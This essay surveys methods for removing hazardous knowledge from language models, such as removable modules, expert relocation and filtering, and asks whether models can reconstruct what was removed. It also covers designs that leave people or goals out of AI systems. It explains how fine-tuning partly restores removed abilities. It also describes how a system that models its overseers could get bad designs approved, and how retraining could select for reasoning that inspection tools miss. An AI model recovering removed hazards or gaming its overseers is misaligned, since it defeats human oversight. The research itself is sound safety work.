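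### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The more realistic experiment used models with 800 million parameters. The general text was 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, program code and scientific papers. The four special subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25 per cent of the total. Roland and colleagues included scientific papers in the general text so that the model could learn the format of a paper there. Otherwise a virology module might have appeared to contain knowledge of virology when it mostly contained the conventions of academic writing.

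GRAM performed nearly the same as filtering on general text, the subjects it kept and the subjects it removed. It produced five versions of the model from one training run, using as much computation as a single ordinary model, while filtering needed five runs. To test whether the removal lasted, the researchers trained each model for up to 200 passes over half a million tokens from a removed subject. This mostly reversed the effect of another unlearning method, which makes a finished model's predictions on the subject as uncertain as possible. GRAM resisted the retraining about as well as filtering did. Half a million tokens is a small sample, and the researchers expect that an attacker with far more text could recover part of the ability even from a filtered model.

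The researchers also tested a simpler method. They trained a model only on general text, froze it, and then trained a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each subject. With correct labels, these adapters kept and removed subjects about as well as GRAM, so the separation doesn't depend on GRAM's particular training rules. The adapters generally got worse when more than one was switched on, which would matter to a hospital that needs both virology and nuclear medicine. GRAM's virology score, by contrast, was about as good with all four modules on as with the virology module alone, even though GRAM had never trained with all four on together.

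GRAM had a clearer advantage when labels were missing. In a separate test with 400 million parameters and smaller modules, the researchers removed the labels from half of the training data. Filtering and the adapter method had to treat the unlabelled text as general text, while GRAM switched on all its modules and trained the whole model on it. With all the modules then switched off, GRAM's average ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for each of the other two methods (lower is better). On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and filtering 0.99. Absorption would produce these results, but Roland and colleagues didn't measure the gradients to confirm that it was the cause.

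So GRAM can outperform filtering only because a filter that misses half of the hazardous documents works badly. Its advantage for a developer depends on how well real filters work. The word search in *Deep Ignorance* missed very little, but only because it also flagged a lot of harmless text. With GRAM, a developer could label only the clear cases and leave the doubtful ones unlabelled, instead of deciding whether to discard them.

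### Larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the training data along with the size. This tests the usual worry about small experiments, that a larger model would blend its subjects together more thoroughly. As the models grew, filtered models stayed about as good as unfiltered ones on general text and virology but fell further behind on the removed subjects. GRAM with only virology switched on had results close to those of the filtered models at every size.

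Their explanation is that a small model learns little beyond general language, which it can pick up from any text. A larger model also learns things that only virology or nuclear physics papers contain, so it misses more when it is trained without them. If that is right, detailed hazardous knowledge becomes easier to separate from the rest as models grow, because it makes up more of what they have learned about the subject. Orgad and colleagues' pruning results for harmful answers also improved with model size.

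The removed subjects also became harder to recover by further training as the models grew, but the test became easier to pass because the researchers always used half a million tokens for the recovery. That was about a fifth of the text on the subject that the smallest model would have been given in ordinary training, and about 0.2 per cent for the largest. The researchers acknowledge this. A fairer test would have increased the recovery data along with the models. They also made only one run at each of the two largest sizes. At 5 billion parameters GRAM's virology score was suspiciously high, which they traced to a change in how the program combined gradients from different batches.

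### Adding removable experts to a finished model

SGTM and GRAM must be used from the start of pretraining, but most developers already have expensive models trained without them. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called REX that moves hazardous knowledge within a model that has already been trained. It requires a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router picks a few experts for each token. The researchers used three such models, including Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 256 experts in each layer and uses eight of them for each token, plus one more that is always on.

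They first add eight new experts to each layer by copying existing ones. To find the right ones to copy, they count how often the router picks each expert for hazardous text and for ordinary text, and take the difference:

Δ<sub>i</sub> = f<sub>i</sub><sup>hazardous</sup> − f<sub>i</sub><sup>ordinary</sup>

If the router picks an expert for 30 per cent of biology tokens and 28 per cent of ordinary ones, that expert is a generalist and scores only 2, the difference in percentage points. An expert picked for 15 per cent of biology tokens and 3 per cent of ordinary ones scores 12, so it is the better one to copy. After copying the chosen experts, the researchers weaken the originals. In Qwen3.5, they halve the originals' weights for biology. Setting those weights to zero would have badly damaged the model's general ability, and leaving them unchanged would have let the originals keep competing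 with the copies for biology tokens.

The model is then trained further on both hazardous and ordinary text. Hazardous text updates only the new experts and the router. Ordinary text updates only the original experts and the router, and the router cannot select the new experts while the model processes it. This trains the original experts to handle general text without the new ones, and any information they hold about the hazardous subject fades because it goes unused.

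Two additional losses train the router to keep the two kinds of text apart. Let z be the share of the routing weight that goes to the new experts, averaged over a batch. The first loss is

λ<sub>h</sub> max(0, 0.75 − z) for hazardous text, and λ<sub>s</sub> max(0, z − 0.02) for ordinary text

with the thresholds for Qwen3.5. The constants λ<sub>h</sub> and λ<sub>s</sub> were 6 and 1. If the new experts get 60 per cent of the weight on a batch of biology text, the loss is 6 × 0.15 = 0.9, and it vanishes once they get 75 per cent. This alone would still let a new expert into the selected eight for an ordinary token with a tiny weight. The second loss therefore looks at the router's scores for ordinary text, and penalises any new expert that comes within a fixed margin of the lowest-scoring original expert among the eight.

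In the stage the researchers call "relocation", Qwen3.5's settings kept the new experts fixed after the copying, so they learned nothing further from the biology text. The training changed the original experts and taught the router where to send biology, so "relocation" is not quite accurate for this model. In the other two models, the new biology experts did learn.

Finally, the researchers delete the new experts and apply a light round of RMU to the remaining ones. They need RMU because some of the hazardous knowledge stays in the original experts and in the parts of the network that the training didn't update.

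### How much REX removes

The table shows Qwen3.5's scores at each stage of the procedure for biology. WMDP-Bio is the biology part of WMDP, and random guessing would score 25 per cent on both tests.

| Version of Qwen3.5 | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| New experts deleted, no cleanup | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| New experts deleted, then cleanup | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| The same, with the new experts put back | 80.8% | 80.1% |
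| Original with the cleanup only | 41.6% | 81.8% |

Removing the new experts from the cleaned model lowers its WMDP-Bio score by 48.4 points and its MMLU score by 2.9. Jin and colleagues emphasise these figures, which are good evidence that the experts hold specific knowledge. Without them, the cleaned model does poorly on hazardous biology, and adding them back restores nearly all of the original score. Deleting the same number of random experts from another of the models hardly changed its WMDP-Bio score.

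The loss looks larger when measured against the original Qwen3.5, since MMLU falls from 82.4 to 77.2. More than half of that decline came from ten biology and health subjects, where accuracy fell from 86.9 to 66.9 per cent, while in all other subjects it fell from 81.7 to 79.0. Removing computer-security knowledge similarly lowered accuracy in four computer science subjects from 81.8 to 58.5 per cent. Removal sometimes hurt performance in less closely related subjects too. After Gemma 4 lost its computer-security knowledge, the share of school mathematics problems it solved in one set fell from 71 to 54 per cent, though later fine-tuning brought it back to 70.

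The cleanup also accounted for a large share of the forgetting. Applied to the original model by itself, it lowered the WMDP-Bio score to 41.6 per cent and MMLU by less than a point. Judged by these two scores alone, adding the new experts was a poor trade-off, because it lowered WMDP-Bio by another 9 points but also lowered MMLU by nearly 5 more.

The case for removable parts rests on how the models responded to later fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned them on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with the life-science material taken out. After standard RMU unlearning, Qwen3.5's score on WMDP-Bio rose from 44.1 to 78.3 per cent during this fine-tuning. With REX, it rose only from 32.4 to 42.8. REX had the lowest score of all usable methods in every combination of model and subject, but it kept less of its advantage on Intern-S2, the third model, where its score rose from 29.6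 to 55.0.

But REX achieved these figures under favourable conditions. The researchers put the new experts back before fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards. During fine-tuning, the router sent anything resembling biology to those experts, so most of the recovered knowledge collected there and was deleted with them. A company can do this with its own model before release, but someone who downloads the released model can't, because the experts are no longer in it. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5 after permanently deleting the experts, its score rose to 63.0 per cent.

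That is almost the same as the 62.9 per cent the model scored after the deletion and before the cleanup. Intern-S2 showed the same pattern, with 64.6 and 64.3 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning apparently undid the cleanup in these two models but not the effect of the deletion. The lasting loss in Qwen3.5 was then about 20 of the 58 points that the original model scored above guessing, or roughly a third.

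The fine-tuning data contained almost no biology, and it raised the original model's score by less than a point. The other 31 points must therefore have come from knowledge still in the weights. REX thus falls well short of removing biology knowledge from an open-weight model, even without deliberate training on biology, which the researchers didn't try. It did better with computer security, where the same direct fine-tuning raised Qwen3.5's score only from 28.2 to 35.9 per cent, compared with 57.6 per cent for the original model.

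Moving knowledge out of a finished model is evidently harder than directing it to the right place from the start. GRAM's core was also exposed to each subject during training, but the model could always store that knowledge in other parts as well. The two methods were tested differently, though, and nobody has yet applied GRAM to a model as large as Qwen3.5.

### Choosing the subjects

All these methods require someone to decide in advance which subjects are hazardous and to supply examples. Roland and colleagues labelled text by its source, so their virology module learned from virology papers in general, whether a paper dealt with vaccines or with making a virus more transmissible. Turning the module off makes the model worse at both topics. The design separates virology from other subjects and lets the developer decide who gets it, but it doesn't separate harmful virology from useful virology.

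For a model on a company's servers, a removable module is an improvement over filtering. The company can give a vaccine laboratory access to the virology module and withhold it from an accounting firm, whose users then can't activate it however they word their requests. An attacker who passes the vetting still gets everything in the module. The developer of an open-weight model has to make one choice for everyone, and if it removes the module, the vaccine laboratory loses that knowledge, just as it does with filtering.

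Narrower modules might reduce this loss. In the experiment with children's stories, the researchers increased the number of modules from 4 to 20 and divided the same amount of special text among them. The core and the kept topics did as well as before, while the ratio on removed topics rose modestly, staying between about 0.65 and 0.74. But stories about aliens and stories about bygone eras are much easier to tell apart than two kinds of virology, and a module for only dangerous protocols would need labels that experts might dispute.

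The evidence for GRAM also consists entirely of losses. A higher loss on virology papers means that the model predicts their words less well, and the researchers found the increase concentrated in technical terms. The model may not be equally bad at answering a question about a pathogen or finding the error in someone's experiment, which they never tested. They also don't know whether instruction training would preserve the separation. That question seems important because, in the REX results, fine-tuning on unrelated instructions was enough to restore much of what the cleanup had suppressed.

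Roland and colleagues also accept that where an unwanted ability overlaps heavily with a wanted one, no method may be able to separate them cleanly. The losses in medicine and health subjects suggest how far this applies to biology. Much of that damage may come from drawing the boundary around a whole subject, which better labels could correct, but some probably occurs because the wanted and unwanted abilities need the same information. Other bad outputs don't belong to a particular subject. A driving model has no separate body of collision knowledge to put in a module. Deception can occur in a letter about anything, and a developer who wanted a module for it would first have to decide which documents to label.

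## Whether general competence can rebuild what was removed

Even if a developer correctly labels every dangerous protocol and keeps them all out of a model, the model may still be able to work one out from the ordinary chemistry, biology and engineering left in. A model has the highest degree of inability, absence beyond reconstruction, only if it cannot do this. The problem mainly concerns usable hazardous know-how, because a driving model can work out a collision directly from the positions of two cars, and being abusive takes hardly any special information.

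### The reconstruction argument

Some critics of data filtering think it must eventually fail, however good the filter is. Their argument has three premises:

- Hazardous knowledge leaves traces in material that developers want to keep. Textbooks explain the underlying science, news reports describe attacks, and safety manuals list what not to do.
- A capable general model can combine these traces into the missing knowledge.
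- The model uses the same ability to combine facts in research, engineering and everyday problem-solving.

If all three are true, deleting a protocol from the training data cannot stop a sufficiently capable model from reconstructing it. The developer would also have to delete the surrounding science or make the model worse at reasoning, and either would ruin the model for most users. A better filter would not solve this, because even one that removed every copy of the protocol would leave the textbooks in the data.

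The weak point is the phrase "sufficiently capable". How capable a model has to be depends on how much the remaining material gives away.

### How much the remaining text gives away

Let K be the removed knowledge and D everything the model may still learn from. The conditional entropy H(K | D) measures how uncertain an ideal reasoner would still be about K after reading all of D. It is the same kind of quantity used earlier to measure the loss from a deletion.

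Suppose a procedure has ten settings, each with four equally likely values, and the permitted literature reveals seven of them. The other three leave 2 bits of uncertainty each, or 64 possible combinations. Reasoning alone cannot identify the right one, because the permitted literature is consistent with all 64, so somebody has to test them. If the literature revealed only two settings, 65,536 combinations would remain.

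When the uncertainty is zero, thought alone is enough in principle but may be impractical. For example, the product of two very large primes determines both primes, but nobody knows a practical way to find them with an ordinary computer. So the premise about traces can be true even if the premise about combining them is false.

Developers can increase the uncertainty by removing more of the surrounding text, as the broad word search in *Deep Ignorance* probably did, but the model then learns less about neighbouring subjects.

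Roland and colleagues found that filtered models fell further behind on the missing subjects as they grew, at least up to 5 billion parameters. This is evidence against automatic reconstruction, because the filtered models should have caught up if bigger models routinely rebuilt those subjects. However, the researchers gave the models no time to reason.

### Inference during training

A model may also put clues together during training, without writing out any steps. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) calls this inductive out-of-context reasoning, because the clues are in the training data and not in the prompt. The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models that are now several generations old.

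In the best-known experiment, the researchers replaced the names of five real cities with labels such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and compass directions between these cities and known ones. They left out all known cities within 2,000 kilometres and added some noise to the distances. A single distance places the unknown city somewhere on a circle, so the model had to combine several clues to locate it. Asked which city a label stood for, the fine-tuned models gave the right answer, such as Paris, 56 per cent of the time on average. They also did better than the baseline on questions about the city's country and typical food.

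The other four tasks used more abstract clues:

- In the coin task, the models saw individual flips and had to estimate how often each coin landed heads. They were not very accurate at distinguishing a 70 per cent coin from an 80 per cent one, but their probabilities usually leaned the right way.
- In the function task, they saw inputs and outputs of simple arithmetic functions. They could often state the rule, even an unusual one such as x + 883, but had trouble with more complicated formulas.
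- In a harder version, the examples came from two functions without names. The models identified the pair more often than the baseline but still did poorly.
- In the parity task, they learned only whether certain sums of zeros and ones were odd or even. If X1 + X2 is odd, X2 + X3 is even and X1 + X2 + X3 is odd, then X1 must be 1 and the others 0, although none of these clues determines any variable by itself. GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of about 80 per cent.

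GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both. Even so, they thought models of that time were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences needed to recover dangerous knowledge.

The city experiment is also easier than rebuilding a protocol because the models had already learned a great deal about Paris and only had to link it to its new name. A model that has never seen a protocol would have no existing knowledge of it to link the clues to. The experiment also supplied 5,045 clues per city in much the same format, whereas real traces would be scattered among unrelated documents. Finding the 883 in x + 883 is closer to reconstruction, though the models had already learned addition well.

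Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) got a much more negative result in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*. They fine-tuned several open-weight models on facts about invented people until the models could repeat at least 90 per cent of the facts, then asked questions that required two of them. The table shows the scores on the simpler questions, and the scores when the facts were in the prompt instead.

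| Question | Guessing | Facts learned in training | Facts in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do two people share a birth year, given each person's year? | 50% | 50.8% | 100% |
| When was someone born, given the birth year of a person of the same age? | 5% | 5.0% | 100% |
| Do two people share a birth year, given that each shares one with a third person? | 50% | 50.5% | 89.3% |

The models had learned the facts and could reason with them, but apparently could not retrieve and combine them unprompted. Putting the two facts next to each other in the training text barely helped. Teaching the models to write out the relevant facts before answering helped them compare two birth years, but did not help them recall who was the same age as whom.

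The two studies are compatible because they tested different kinds of inference. In the city experiment, models had thousands of clues to one familiar answer, while Hu and colleagues required models to connect two isolated facts about strangers. Rebuilding a procedure would probably involve both kinds, and the second seems harder for a model to do without writing out its reasoning.

Combining facts quickly gets harder to learn as the number of facts in the chain grows. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on facts about invented people linked by relations such as "teacher" and "instructor". A question might ask for the teacher of somebody's instructor, which takes two steps. With 500 people and 20 relations, the models needed about ten times as many training questions to learn three-step chains as two-step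 ones, and 100 times as many for four steps.

The number of possible chains explains most of this increase. With 20 relations, there are 400 two-step combinations, 8,000 three-step ones and 160,000 four-step ones. When the researchers allowed only one relation for each of the first two steps, the models learned four-step questions from the original amount of data. Teaching short chains before long ones also reduced the data needed, but did not remove the problem.

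A hazardous procedure could have far more than four steps, and the training data would contain no practice questions about it. Models like these therefore seem unlikely to silently reconstruct a whole procedure during training. The experiments used small or old models, so they are a poor guide to how much of a procedure the largest current models could infer.

### Reasoning when someone uses the model

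A model that writes out its reasoning can avoid much of this difficulty by splitting a four-step question into four one-step questions and using each written answer in the next step. The high scores when the facts are in the prompt suggest that this could help a lot, provided that the model can recall each fact. If a model fails to answer a question immediately, a developer therefore cannot conclude that it would still fail after several hours of work.

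A user's clues can also activate something the model learned in training. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always answered in German, Albatross gave wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl used words that began with vowels. The training data contained no examples of these answers. They then put such examples in the prompt, as if the model had written them itself, and asked the model its name.

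GPT-4o became more likely to call itself Pangolin after seeing answers in German. It showed no such improvement for the other two chatbots, and it became less likely to name Axolotl after seeing words that began with vowels. The smaller model had trouble with all three names. So the models sometimes combined a learned description with new evidence, but not reliably, even with only three chatbots to choose from.

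Sometimes the user or a search tool supplies the missing knowledge. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could answer questions about biology papers when given the abstracts, which required them to read but not to reconstruct much. In the earlier formula, a document that reveals one more of the unknown settings reduces the combinations from 64 to 16, and a search tool adds most of the public internet to D.

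These routes call for different safeguards. A company can block a search tool or check what its model writes while reasoning. Neither safeguard works for an open-weight model, whose users can also let it reason for as long as they can pay for the computing time. Inference during training is harder to notice, because no training document states the conclusion and the model may use it without writing it down.

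### Theorems and laboratory facts

The argument that a model can reconstruct what was removed is strongest in mathematics. A theorem follows from its axioms, so a model that knows the axioms can derive it unless the derivation is too difficult. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) mentions two recent results to which leading AI models contributed. One was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a system of polynomials has an inverse. The other was a construction in which a solution to the equations of fluid flow breaks down in a finite time. If models can help find mathematics that nobody has written down, deleting a known theorem from the training data is unlikely to keep a strong model from rediscovering it.

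Other facts cannot be deduced. Uzunoglu and colleagues use a distinction from earlier work by Kalai and Vempala between systematic facts, which follow from rules, and arbitrary facts, which someone has to observe. A model can work out which of two decimals is larger without having seen the pair before, but it cannot work out the year a novel was published.

Laboratory know-how lies somewhere in between. A reaction's best temperature follows from physics in principle, but it may be so hard to calculate that chemists have to measure it. Much practical skill is similar, such as knowing how a particular cell culture behaves when something has gone wrong. A model trained without any report of the measurement can suggest a plausible value, but someone has to run an experiment to check it.

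Uzunoglu and colleagues describe this middle region as a frontier, made up of statements that the training data make plausible without settling them. If a share γ of the probability that a model gives to frontier statements falls on true ones, then

discoveries / errors = γ / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.2, the model produces four false statements for each true one. In mathematics, a program can often check a formal proof, so the errors take little effort to filter out. Testing a wrong suggestion in a laboratory takes money and time, and if the materials are dangerous, the person testing it may also get hurt or be noticed.

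The paper also gives an upper limit on how often a model makes discoveries:

expected probability of a discovery ≤ β(μ + CE + ε)

Here β is the highest probability that any frontier statement is true, given the training data, and μ is the share of training documents whose fact appears only once. The calibration error CE measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies, and ε is a sampling error that shrinks as the training data grow. μ comes from an old method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 10 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting is a new species is about 10 per cent. With β at 0.5, μ at 0.1, CE at 0.02 and a negligible ε, at most 6 per cent of the model's statements would be discoveries.

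This limit offers little reassurance about deliberate reconstruction, because it applies to a single statement and someone looking for a hazardous procedure can ask for thousands. If each attempt independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of being right, 1,000 attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of including at least one right answer. The limit also covers discoveries of every kind, so it doesn't show how probable a particular dangerous one is.

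The paper's experiments show that language models can predict some facts from experimental science. The researchers trained models to propose chemical formulas with specified properties and DNA sequence changes that would produce a desired activity. The correct answers dated from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Models whose training data contained more facts that appeared only once made more correct discoveries. Rare facts from one science could also help in another, but only when combined with data from the second. If hazardous subjects work the same way, removing a subject's own data would be a real obstacle to rebuilding it from neighbouring fields.

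Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that language models are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at formal proof, but have no mechanism for proposing a new explanation. His example is general relativity, which Einstein developed with very little observational data to generalise from. Even if Zahavy is right, this limitation would provide only limited protection. A model may not need a new theory to rebuild a known protocol, because people who know the protocol have left hints about it in papers, patents and news reports.

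### Models trained on old text

A model trained only on text from before a certain date provides a cleaner test of reconstruction. If it comes up with a later invention, and its training data contains no later text, it must have worked out the invention itself.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later ideas, such as the 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines and the 1942 photocopying patent. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has similarly asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity. Levine and colleagues raise these questions but do not answer them.

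In a smaller test, the researchers showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few programs in Python, a modern programming language, and gave them 100 attempts to write each of a set of new ones. These models did far worse than models of the same design trained on web pages, which include code, and their only correct programs were single lines or slight changes to the examples. For instance, when the prompt contained a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. The pre-1931 models improved slowly with more training.

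So general knowledge from before 1931 and a few examples were enough for a small part of programming. Talkie is weak by current standards, and a stronger model might manage more. Talkie's developers also trained a version on modern web text with the same amount of computation. That version scored higher on knowledge tests, and leaving out questions that made no sense in 1930 closed only about half the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that scanning errors in old books and differences in subject matter explain much of the rest.

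Later text is hard to keep out of the training data. An old book may have a modern introduction, or a catalogue may give the wrong date. An earlier version of talkie could output facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the current one can output some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. An apparent discovery by such a model could therefore come from later text in its training data.

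Asking a model about events after its training cutoff does not reliably reveal leaks. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses questions about 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025, and a correct answer about an event after the cutoff indicates a leak. But a model may have read about an event and be unable to recall it, as the paper acknowledges. A correct answer about an earlier event may also come from a modern account that leaked into the data.

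Researchers can also measure how well a model predicts descriptions of each year. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) does this for a classical Chinese model with a cutoff in 1840, using histories compiled later. Predictions got worse for events after the cutoff, but they also got worse in other models of older text, including one trained on one of the test histories. So worse predictions don't prove that the cutoff held.

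A successful rediscovery without leaks would be strong evidence for the reconstruction argument, but a failure would be weaker evidence against it, because text from 1930 contains some of the ideas that led to photocopying but no traces of the finished invention. A modern dataset filtered to remove a protocol may still contain papers that cite it, discuss its results or warn about it. A model that could not invent photocopying from 1930 text might easily reconstruct it from modern text with only the technical descriptions removed.

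### Harmless parts with a harmful combination

A hazardous ability may also be split across components, so a developer who tests each one separately can find nothing wrong even though together they can do something forbidden. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that this can happen, using an example with only three capabilities.

Let A and B be harmless capabilities and F a forbidden one, with the single rule that anyone who has both A and B can do F. The closure of a set of capabilities, written cl, is everything its owner can reach by applying the rules until nothing new appears. Then

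cl({A}) = {A}

cl({B}) = {B}

cl({A, B}) = {A, B, F}

An agent with only A and an agent with only B are each safe, but together they can reach F. This could not happen if each rule required only one capability, because one of them could then reach F alone.

The proof concerns software agents that share capabilities, not the weights of a neural network. Spera accepts that the mathematics is not new, and computer-security researchers have studied combinations of harmless permissions for decades. The proof also assumes a rule that A and B together lead to F, so it cannot show that any particular pair of harmless subjects is dangerous. Spera found that 42.6 per cent of 900 recorded tasks that used several software tools included a step needing two or more capabilities at once, but these were ordinary tasks.

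Removable modules need to be tested in combination, and 20 modules allow more than a million combinations. Spera proves that every subset of a safe set is safe, which would let a developer test only the largest combination each customer can use, provided that an added capability never interferes with another. In a neural network, a module might contribute to a refusal, so switching it off could make the model more dangerous.

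A filtered model can also form such a combination with a user who supplies the hazardous papers, and a test without those papers would miss it.

### Where the limit lies

Removal is still useful despite the reconstruction argument. A model that needs days of reasoning and dozens of experiments to recover a protocol still lacks the protocol, and brief further training on other subjects would not bring it back, so the model can satisfy the third degree of inability, absence. The argument does limit claims to the fourth degree. If the remaining material determines the answer and the model reasons well enough, no developer can promise that it will never work the answer out.

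Removal is least effective in mathematics and probably almost as ineffective in computer security. A program's flaws can be worked out from its code, and an attacker can often test an idea in seconds. Jin and colleagues removed computer-security knowledge more durably than biology knowledge, but they measured this with multiple-choice questions, which don't test whether a model could still find a flaw by reading code. Removal should be more effective for laboratory procedures, where a model without the measurements has to guess and needs an experiment to check each guess. This protection would weaken if models became better at predicting experimental results or could run the experiments themselves.

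A useful claim about the fourth degree therefore has to specify which model the developer tested, which documents and tools the model had, how long it could reason and how many experiments it could run. A more capable model would need a new test, even if it were trained on the same filtered data.

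## Leaving people out of the model, or leaving judgement to a separate system

A model that lacks one protocol may rebuild it from related subjects that the developers kept. Developers could leave out most of those subjects too, or they could keep everything in the model and rely on another part of the system to prevent harm. Researchers have proposed designs of both kinds, mostly for AI systems far more capable than those that existed at the time.

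### Systems that know little about people

To deceive people, a swindler has to know what they want, believe and tend to overlook. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), the safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that more developers try to build advanced AI systems that don't learn these things. They are mainly concerned with harmful conduct, especially manipulation. Such a system would lack the knowledge it needs to manipulate people, whereas a system that only refuses to manipulate them could still have that knowledge.

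A "human model" here means a learned model of people's preferences, or of how people think and behave. Many proposals for making AI systems safe rely on one, because they train the system on what people approve of or choose.

Their main argument is about testing. Suppose an AI system designs a public transport network for a new city, and engineers inspect the design before anyone builds it. The argument has four steps:

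- The engineers can judge only whether the design looks good to them.
- A system that models people can learn what looks good to engineers as well as what makes a network good.
- Where the two differ, training the system to win approval favours designs that look good.
- The engineers' approval is therefore weaker evidence of quality if the system models people.

Suppose 60 per cent of the designs are good, and the engineers approve 90 per cent of these. If the system knows nothing about engineers, they might approve only 10 per cent of the bad designs. The share of approved designs that are good is then

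(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 0.93

If the system has learned what engineers overlook, they might approve 80 per cent of the bad designs, and the share falls to 0.63. The inspection catches far fewer of the bad designs, even though the designs are no worse on average than before.

Leaving out human models would reduce this problem without removing it. If engineers reject a strange design and adjust the system until they like the result, they may select a system whose faults they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this, but expect the effect to be weaker because it happens only when people revise the system, while training for approval is constant.

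They also argue that models of people make programming mistakes more dangerous. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of an objective, a puzzle-solving system becomes bad at puzzles, but one that accurately models what people want may work against them. A system that can predict people's reactions also needs only a small change to start exploiting people.

Two further concerns are more speculative. A detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer. And since people pursue goals, a system that learns to predict them might develop parts that pursue goals too, although Kumar and Garrabrant think modelling people increases this risk only slightly.

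### Training only on science and mathematics

In 2020 the safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a proposal called STEM AI, in which developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would also examine its internal workings to check that it was not reasoning about anything outside its training environment. The hope is that the model would be a powerful scientific problem-solver but much less able to trick people than a model trained on ordinary human writing.

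Scientific problems still contain information about the people who wrote them. An exercise about the load on a bridge shows that its author's species builds bridges, and a textbook that moves from easy to hard problems shows what its readers find difficult. Kumar and Garrabrant note that even puzzles carry some information about their designers. Research papers would contain much more, because scientists write them to convince other scientists. A very capable model might infer a lot from such traces, though learning that people build bridges is far from learning how to defraud them. Environments generated by a program would probably reveal less than human writing.

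STEM AI would also leave usable hazardous know-how in the model. A model trained intensively on biology, chemistry and engineering is especially likely to contain a weapon protocol or work one out. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* took almost the opposite approach, removing part of biology and keeping most writing about people. A developer worried about both manipulation and weapons would have to remove writing about people and much of science.

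Leaving people out of a model would severely reduce its general modelling ability, because so much of what happens depends on what people do. Such a model can't predict whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb, how a disease will spread through a city or whether a new product will sell. STEM AI might be an excellent tool for narrow technical work, but it would predict some things outside the removed domain less well than before.

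A system that doesn't model people could also be hard to use for good ends. Kumar and Garrabrant ask how anyone would turn an ability such as proving theorems into a better future without a system that understands what people want. And one careful developer can't stop others from building systems that model people.

### Giving up human oversight

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, raised a different objection in a 2021 conversation with Garrabrant. People might make an advanced system much safer by overseeing how it reasons as well as its answers. But a system trained to satisfy human overseers is likely to learn about them. Developers who rule out human models would have to give up this kind of oversight, and the system might learn to reason in a dangerous way without anyone correcting it.

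Garrabrant replied that manipulation and poor oversight are separate risks that both deserve some effort. He thought work on avoiding human models was much more neglected. Shah considered a successful plan with very little human modelling much less likely, and wanted a lot more work on oversight. But he favoured steering AI towards tasks such as physics and engineering, which require less knowledge of people than sales and marketing.

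Shah's objection is strong for systems that might develop goals of their own, since correct answers would not reveal those goals. It is weaker when people only observe the reasoning and never use what they see to train the system. Hubinger's proposal might meet this condition, because inspecting a model doesn't by itself teach the model anything about the inspectors. But if developers retrained the model each time they saw something suspicious, they could select for reasoning that their tools fail to detect.

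Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should probably decide early whether a system will model people, because a model of people should be either very good or absent. The developers of today's large language models have in effect already decided to model people, by training the systems on human writing.

### A model without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping people in the model and leaving out goals instead. It sets out a research plan for a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and answer questions about it but would not try to change it.

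The system has two parts. A world model generates theories of the causes and effects that could explain the observed data. A neural network, called the inference machine, uses these theories to estimate the probability of any proposed answer to a question.

The world model gives each theory T a weight that depends on its simplicity and on how well it predicts the data D. In standard notation,

P(T | D) ∝ 2<sup>−L(T)</sup> × P(D | T)

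where L(T) is the length of the theory in bits and the sign ∝ means "is proportional to". A theory that is 10 bits longer than another starts with 1,024 times less weight, so it has to predict the data better to compete. The inference machine then approximates an average over all the theories:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ<sub>T</sub> P(Y | X, T) P(T | D)

Here X is the question and Y is a possible answer. Suppose two theories about a new drug explain the data equally well. According to one, the drug will kill 10 per cent of patients, and according to the other it is harmless. Averaged over the two theories, the risk of death is 5 per cent. Ordinary training could settle on either theory, so it might put the risk at zero. Bengio and colleagues want the system to keep track of its uncertainty to avoid overconfident mistakes like this.

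The researchers use the board game Go to explain why the system has two parts. The rules fit on a page, but playing well requires a large neural network. A program can use the rules to generate as many practice games as it needs. Similarly, they hope to learn a fairly compact world model from real data and then use it to generate examples for training the inference machine.

The system would also distinguish what is true from what people write. Unlike an ordinary language model, it would treat a written sentence as an event with several possible causes. The sentence might be true, or its author might be mistaken or lying. The system could therefore recognise a swindler's letter as something a swindler would write, while giving a low probability to the promised money existing.

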